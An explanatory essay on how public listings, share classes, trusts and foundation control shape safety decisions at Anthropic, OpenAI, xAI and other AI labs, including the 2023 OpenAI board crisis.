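SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed before Anthropic, in June 2026, at a valuation of $1.75tn. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that the two companies are hard to compare because SpaceX already had a successful rocket business. A safety decision that halved xAI's revenue would affect SpaceX's shares much less than one that halved Anthropic's revenue would affect Anthropic's, so xAI may face less pressure from the stock market for each dollar of revenue it gives up.

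SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic, a direct competitor of its own lab, xAI. This brings in revenue immediately, whereas using the same chips to train xAI's models would mean higher costs now and uncertain revenue later. We would expect a company trying to please shareholders to make that choice. But SpaceX signed the first contract before it listed, so it may have wanted to improve its accounts before selling shares, or it may have had more chips than xAI could use.

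Two Chinese labs, Zhipu (Z.ai in English) and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Of the two, only Zhipu is in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, where it received a D−. Zhipu was also one of the five companies that answered the Institute's questionnaire, while DeepSeek, which is private, did not answer. This fits the idea that listed companies are more open, but Alibaba, which has been listed for many years, did not answer either.

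Listed and private companies had almost the same average score in the Index. When the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, Z.ai and the owners of Google DeepMind, Meta's AI business and Alibaba Cloud were listed. These four AI companies averaged 1.27. The five whose owners were still private, including Anthropic and xAI, averaged 1.28. The private group had both the best and the worst scores, and nine companies are far too few to rule out an effect of being listed.

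## Legal structures meant to protect safety from shareholders

Shareholders who think a company is giving up too much profit can usually vote out its directors or sue them. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted unusual legal structures that weaken both threats, so their directors have more freedom to put safety ahead of profit. Whether the directors use that freedom depends largely on who chooses them and who can replace them.

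### What the directors must balance

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

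Neither the law nor the courts have explained how directors should strike this balance, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a critical study of both labs by two Harvard legal scholars. Directors could weigh the three interests equally or give profit a weight of only 20%. Their decision is lawful if they inform themselves, have no personal interest in the outcome and choose something a person of sound judgment could approve.

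The law lets directors sacrifice profit for safety but rarely requires them to. In the earlier example, a two-month delay to a new model cost a lab $830m in sales. A board that chose this delay would easily pass the legal test, but so would a board that read the safety team's warnings, decided that the model's benefits outweighed the risks and released it on time.

Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance. At a private company, they must hold at least 2% of the shares. At a listed one, they need 2% or $2m worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore cut the minimum stake from more than $20bn to $2m, and many of its employees could now qualify. A shareholder could argue that the directors were too reckless or too cautious, but would be unlikely to win either case. OpenAI's charter also spares directors from paying damages over the balance unless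 they had a conflict of interest.

People harmed by a model can sue for their injuries, but they can't use public benefit corporation law to make directors consider their interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this gap as a reason for adding a second safeguard, a group of trustees who choose most of the company's directors.

### Who votes on what at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of ordinary shares, which separate the right to vote from the right to profits.

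| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the vote on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specific matters | No |
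| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

General matters include electing the other three directors. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the founders can therefore fill those seats whatever the other shareholders want. Each founder also owns about 240m Class A shares. Together the founders' shares are roughly a tenth of the company, so without the Class F share they would be far from a majority.

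Anthropic introduced the Class F share with its listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the share was meant to help protect the founders from outside shareholders. The founders keep its votes even if they give away nearly all their other shares. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Public shareholders could therefore decide an issue that divided the founders, but they have almost no influence while the founders agree.

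The trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely, and choose new trustees by majority vote. The four in office are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

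### A dispute over delaying a model

Suppose Anthropic's safety team wants two more months to fix a problem in a profitable new model, and Dario Amodei agrees but outside shareholders don't. Anthropic's legal structure protects him well. The shareholders can't vote on the release date, outvote the founders, or remove the trust's directors. They can sell their shares or sue, though they would probably lose.

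If Amodei wants to release the model and the trust's four directors don't, the four can outvote the other three. They could also replace him as chief executive if he refused to wait. If the four sided with Amodei, the trust could replace them. Assuming the trustees decide this by majority, three people with no money at stake could replace most of the board of a trillion-dollar company.

That power is not fully secure, because one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, and a dispute over that seat could leave the trust with only three directors of its own choice. The directors and trustees can also act only on problems they learn about in time. The trust receives advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but the trustees might never hear of a decision to shorten a safety test.

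Vacancies have also weakened the trust's control. In 2023 it could choose one of five directors, and this was due to rise to three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority, in a statement quoted by the business ethicist Ewan Kingston. But one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026).

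That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie. So for more than four months, Amodei could have won a vote in which the two groups disagreed, even though the trust had the right to choose a majority of the board.

The structure doesn't force a delay if the founders, the trust and its directors all want to release the model. The safety team has no veto, though employees who disagree could resign or speak publicly.

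### Who can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. This would help explain why Anthropic created Class E shares, which let employees vote on a few matters without changing the balance in ordinary votes.

The terms were different when Anthropic was private. In late 2025, holders of 85% of the voting shares could override the trust. So could holders of 75% of the founders' shares, half of the earliest investors' voting shares and 75% of later investors' voting shares, acting together. Any group with more than 15% of the votes could have blocked the first method.

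Fried and Reiter call this kind of provision a "kill switch" and think it improves the structure because trustees who can't be removed may do too much as well as too little. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000 while agreeing to let independent directors protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop the brand's sale in Israel by not renewing an Israeli company's licence. The decision led to lawsuits and a boycott of Unilever, hurting its investors. Unilever then overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

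A kill switch can influence trustees even if nobody uses it. Suppose the founders and employees expect that removing the trust would cost Anthropic $50bn, because customers and regulators would lose confidence in the company. They would probably tolerate a delay that cost $1bn, but not a halt to training new models if the halt cost $300bn. Trustees who understood this could insist on modest precautions but might not attempt drastic ones. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Fried as saying that the trustees "can't go too far".

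This restraint reassures investors but could endanger everyone else. If a model could cause a catastrophe, stopping it might be the most valuable thing the trustees ever did. The Ben & Jerry's example is also weak evidence of how often trustees misjudge safety, because a dispute over where to sell ice cream is very different from a decision about a dangerous technology.

Fried and Reiter described the structure before the listing, when investors held much of the power to remove the trust. If Mowshowitz is right about the new terms, the trustees now have less reason to fear outside investors and more reason to fear the founders and staff. Many employees hold valuable shares and would lose money if the trustees blocked a profitable model. But some joined because they were concerned about AI, and might defend the trustees for the same reason.

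### The critics and Anthropic's answer

Critics doubted the trust's power long before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders opposed. The company had kept many of the terms private. In October 2026, loops noted that the trust agreement and a related voting agreement were still not public, and that the voting agreement might limit whom the trust could appoint.

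Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety, a criticism that more disclosure would not resolve. None of the four trustees is best known for AI research, so they may find it hard to reject the founders' technical assurance that a model is safe. However, they can choose directors with more relevant experience. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan at least comes from an industry that routinely spends years testing a product before selling it.

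In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, the Harvard scholar Roberto Tallarita and Frazier (2026) discussed whether a promise of safety can last when keeping it is very expensive. The flexible legal duty offers little help, because directors could gradually give profit more weight without breaking any rule. The main obstacle would be directors and trustees who noticed the change and were willing to oppose it.

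Anthropic says the structure lets it accept lower profits when its mission requires them. It tells investors that the trust should help it balance its goals responsibly, and it describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. This is a good answer to the worry that shareholders will force the company to cut safety work, but a much weaker one to the worry that the founders will misjudge a risk.

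One group would also struggle to formally abandon the mission on its own. A Delaware company can generally give up its public benefit status if the board proposes it and holders of a majority of the votes agree, unless its charter requires more. At Anthropic, the trust chooses most of the board and the founders control most of the votes, so both would normally have to consent.

### How OpenAI's staff defeated its board

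OpenAI's board had more formal power in 2023 than Anthropic's trust has now, and it still lost. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, in which Microsoft owned 49% and other investors and employees also had stakes. OpenAI warned investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because the mission came before profit. Investors could not remove the nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors.

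On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and director. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it. According to press reports that Fried and Reiter cite, some directors also worried that he was selling products too quickly and had told them about the release of ChatGPT only afterwards. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, resigned in protest.

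Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before it became public. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's senior managers then pressed the board to bring Altman back. One executive told the directors that they couldn't have a duty to let the company die. A director replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission", and may well have been legally right.

On 19 November the board appointed another interim chief executive, and Microsoft said it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman, also signed. On 22 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer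 to board meetings.

This is very strong evidence that employees and investors can defeat directors without a shareholder vote or a lawsuit. The directors could keep legal control of OpenAI, but they couldn't stop its staff, its most valuable asset, from leaving for a company that had plenty of money and chips and was ready to employ them.

The episode is weaker evidence about what happens when safety conflicts with profit. The board publicly cited Altman's lack of candour, and Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have had other motives. Employees may have acted out of loyalty to Altman, concern for the value of their shares or anger at a sudden, poorly explained decision. A board that prepared its staff, named a successor they respected and described a specific danger might have done better.

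Amazon and Google could put similar pressure on Anthropic. Amazon owns 14.6% of its shares and Google owns 13.4%, and they supply much of its compute. Zinner notes that contracts also give suppliers rights over financing and unpaid rent, but that there is no evidence they have used these rights to influence Anthropic. Microsoft influenced OpenAI in 2023 without having a board seat.

Staff pressure can also favour safety. If hundreds of Anthropic's researchers threatened to leave over a dangerous release, its founders would find them hard to ignore. The 2023 crisis shows how much power staff can have when they agree, but it doesn't show which side they would take in a different dispute.

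### OpenAI since 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit own a large stake in the business but no longer control it. The company changed this plan after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who insisted that the nonprofit stay in control. The new structure took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of the business, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors 47%.

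The foundation appoints every director of the business. Holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, but the foundation can immediately choose the replacements. At first, these shareholders also needed Microsoft's votes to remove anyone, because employees and other investors held 47 of the 74 percentage points outside the foundation, or about 64%, just short of two-thirds.

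OpenAI's charter is stricter than Delaware law because it requires directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' finances, on safety and security issues. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop the release of a model, even one that is within OpenAI's own risk limits. OpenAI's directors could not lawfully reject the two-month delay in the example just because it would cost $830m, whereas Anthropic's directors could count the lost sales against it.

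| Company | Who chooses most directors | How directors must treat safety | Who can check those who choose the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust | Balance it against profit and other interests | Founders and employees together |
| OpenAI | The foundation | Put the mission first and ignore profit | Two state attorneys general |
| Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX | Their founders | Consider it as part of running a successful company | Nobody with a formal safety role |

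The strength of OpenAI's rule depends on the people who apply it. When the structure took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so the two boards could hardly check each other. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board. The committee is somewhat more independent, because its chair can't be a director of the business, but its members would still have to overrule people they work closely with.

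The attorneys general can intervene if the foundation neglects its mission. Anthropic's trust has no comparable outside supervisor, so in this respect OpenAI's structure is stronger. However, the attorneys general can more easily check who sits on a committee than whether a new model is safe, and they might not learn about a disputed decision until after the model is released.

The agreement with the attorneys general may also change. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to relax it. Financial pressure could then directly weaken a legal protection. SoftBank's conditional investment had already given OpenAI a financial reason to restructure in 2025.

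Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust has publicly overruled its company's leaders on a major release. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026 under its own safety rules, but the delay doesn't show what the committee would do if executives wanted to go ahead.

Foundations have successfully controlled companies such as the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk for decades, but Fried and Reiter argue that these are poor guides to OpenAI. The trust that controls Hershey uses the company's profits to run a school, so it wants the company to make money, whereas OpenAI's mission may require its foundation to stop the business from making money.

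### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary companies, with no legal duty to pursue a public benefit and no trustees to protect one. But their founders have great freedom from other shareholders because they own shares that carry extra votes. These shares give Larry Page and Sergey Brin together a majority of the votes at Alphabet, as they do for Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX.

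Directors' ordinary legal duties also leave them a lot of discretion. Under Delaware law, the directors of a company such as Alphabet must generally serve its shareholders' interests, but courts rarely second-guess how they do it. They could defend delaying a model as a way to avoid lawsuits, protect the brand or keep customers' trust. If a delay cost Alphabet $1bn, that would be less than 1% of its annual profit. Fried and Reiter note that managers of ordinary companies can usually sacrifice some profit for the public good if they do so modestly or occasionally.

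Public benefit status matters more when a company sacrifices a lot of profit, openly and for a long time. Alphabet's directors would find it difficult to announce that they were permanently giving up most of its AI profits for the sake of humanity, while Anthropic's directors could lawfully consider such a plan. The difference in legal duties probably matters little for the delays of weeks or months that labs have accepted so far.

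Founders who control their companies can pursue their priorities over shareholders' objections, but safety may not be one of those priorities. Meta lost tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality, and shareholders who objected could not outvote Zuckerberg. He could presumably have defended an equally expensive safety programme. Yet Meta and SpaceX's xAI, which is also founder-controlled, both scored well below Anthropic and OpenAI in the AI Safety Index.

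### Protection from the founders

The votes that would help Anthropic's founders delay a model against shareholders' wishes would also help them release one that shareholders wanted to delay. If an accident convinced most investors that Anthropic was moving too fast, they still couldn't replace the three directors whom the founders elect.

Anthropic's founders have reasons to hurry that don't come from Wall Street, such as the argument that the company can influence safety more by leading the industry. They also own very large stakes, and each has pledged to give away 80% of those shares. The pledge reduces their personal reward for taking risks, but founders who want to fund good causes still have a reason to want the shares to be worth more.

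In February 2026, nine months before its shares began trading, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development, so public shareholders can't have forced that change. The other leading labs did much the same under quite different legal structures, which suggests that companies protected from their shareholders still face pressure from competitors.

The trust did not prevent this change either. It did not gain the right to choose four directors until that month, and its appointees became a majority only in April. The trustees may also have agreed with the new policy. If trustees accept the founders' argument for racing, the trust would offer little protection, even if it were completely independent of shareholders.

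The trustees' lack of a financial stake is an advantage because they lose nothing personally if a delay lowers the share price. But they depend on the company for information. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, also sits on the board committee that receives advance notice of new trustees. This notice gives the founders a chance to object before the trustees decide, but not a veto. Nasdaq would normally require an independent committee, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls most of the board.

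The founders' control may end, because the Class F share disappears if fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it for 90 days in a row. The board would then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so that outside shareholders couldn't quickly replace the directors they elect. The Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the Class F share is gone, which would make the trustees' understanding of AI safety much more important than it is now.
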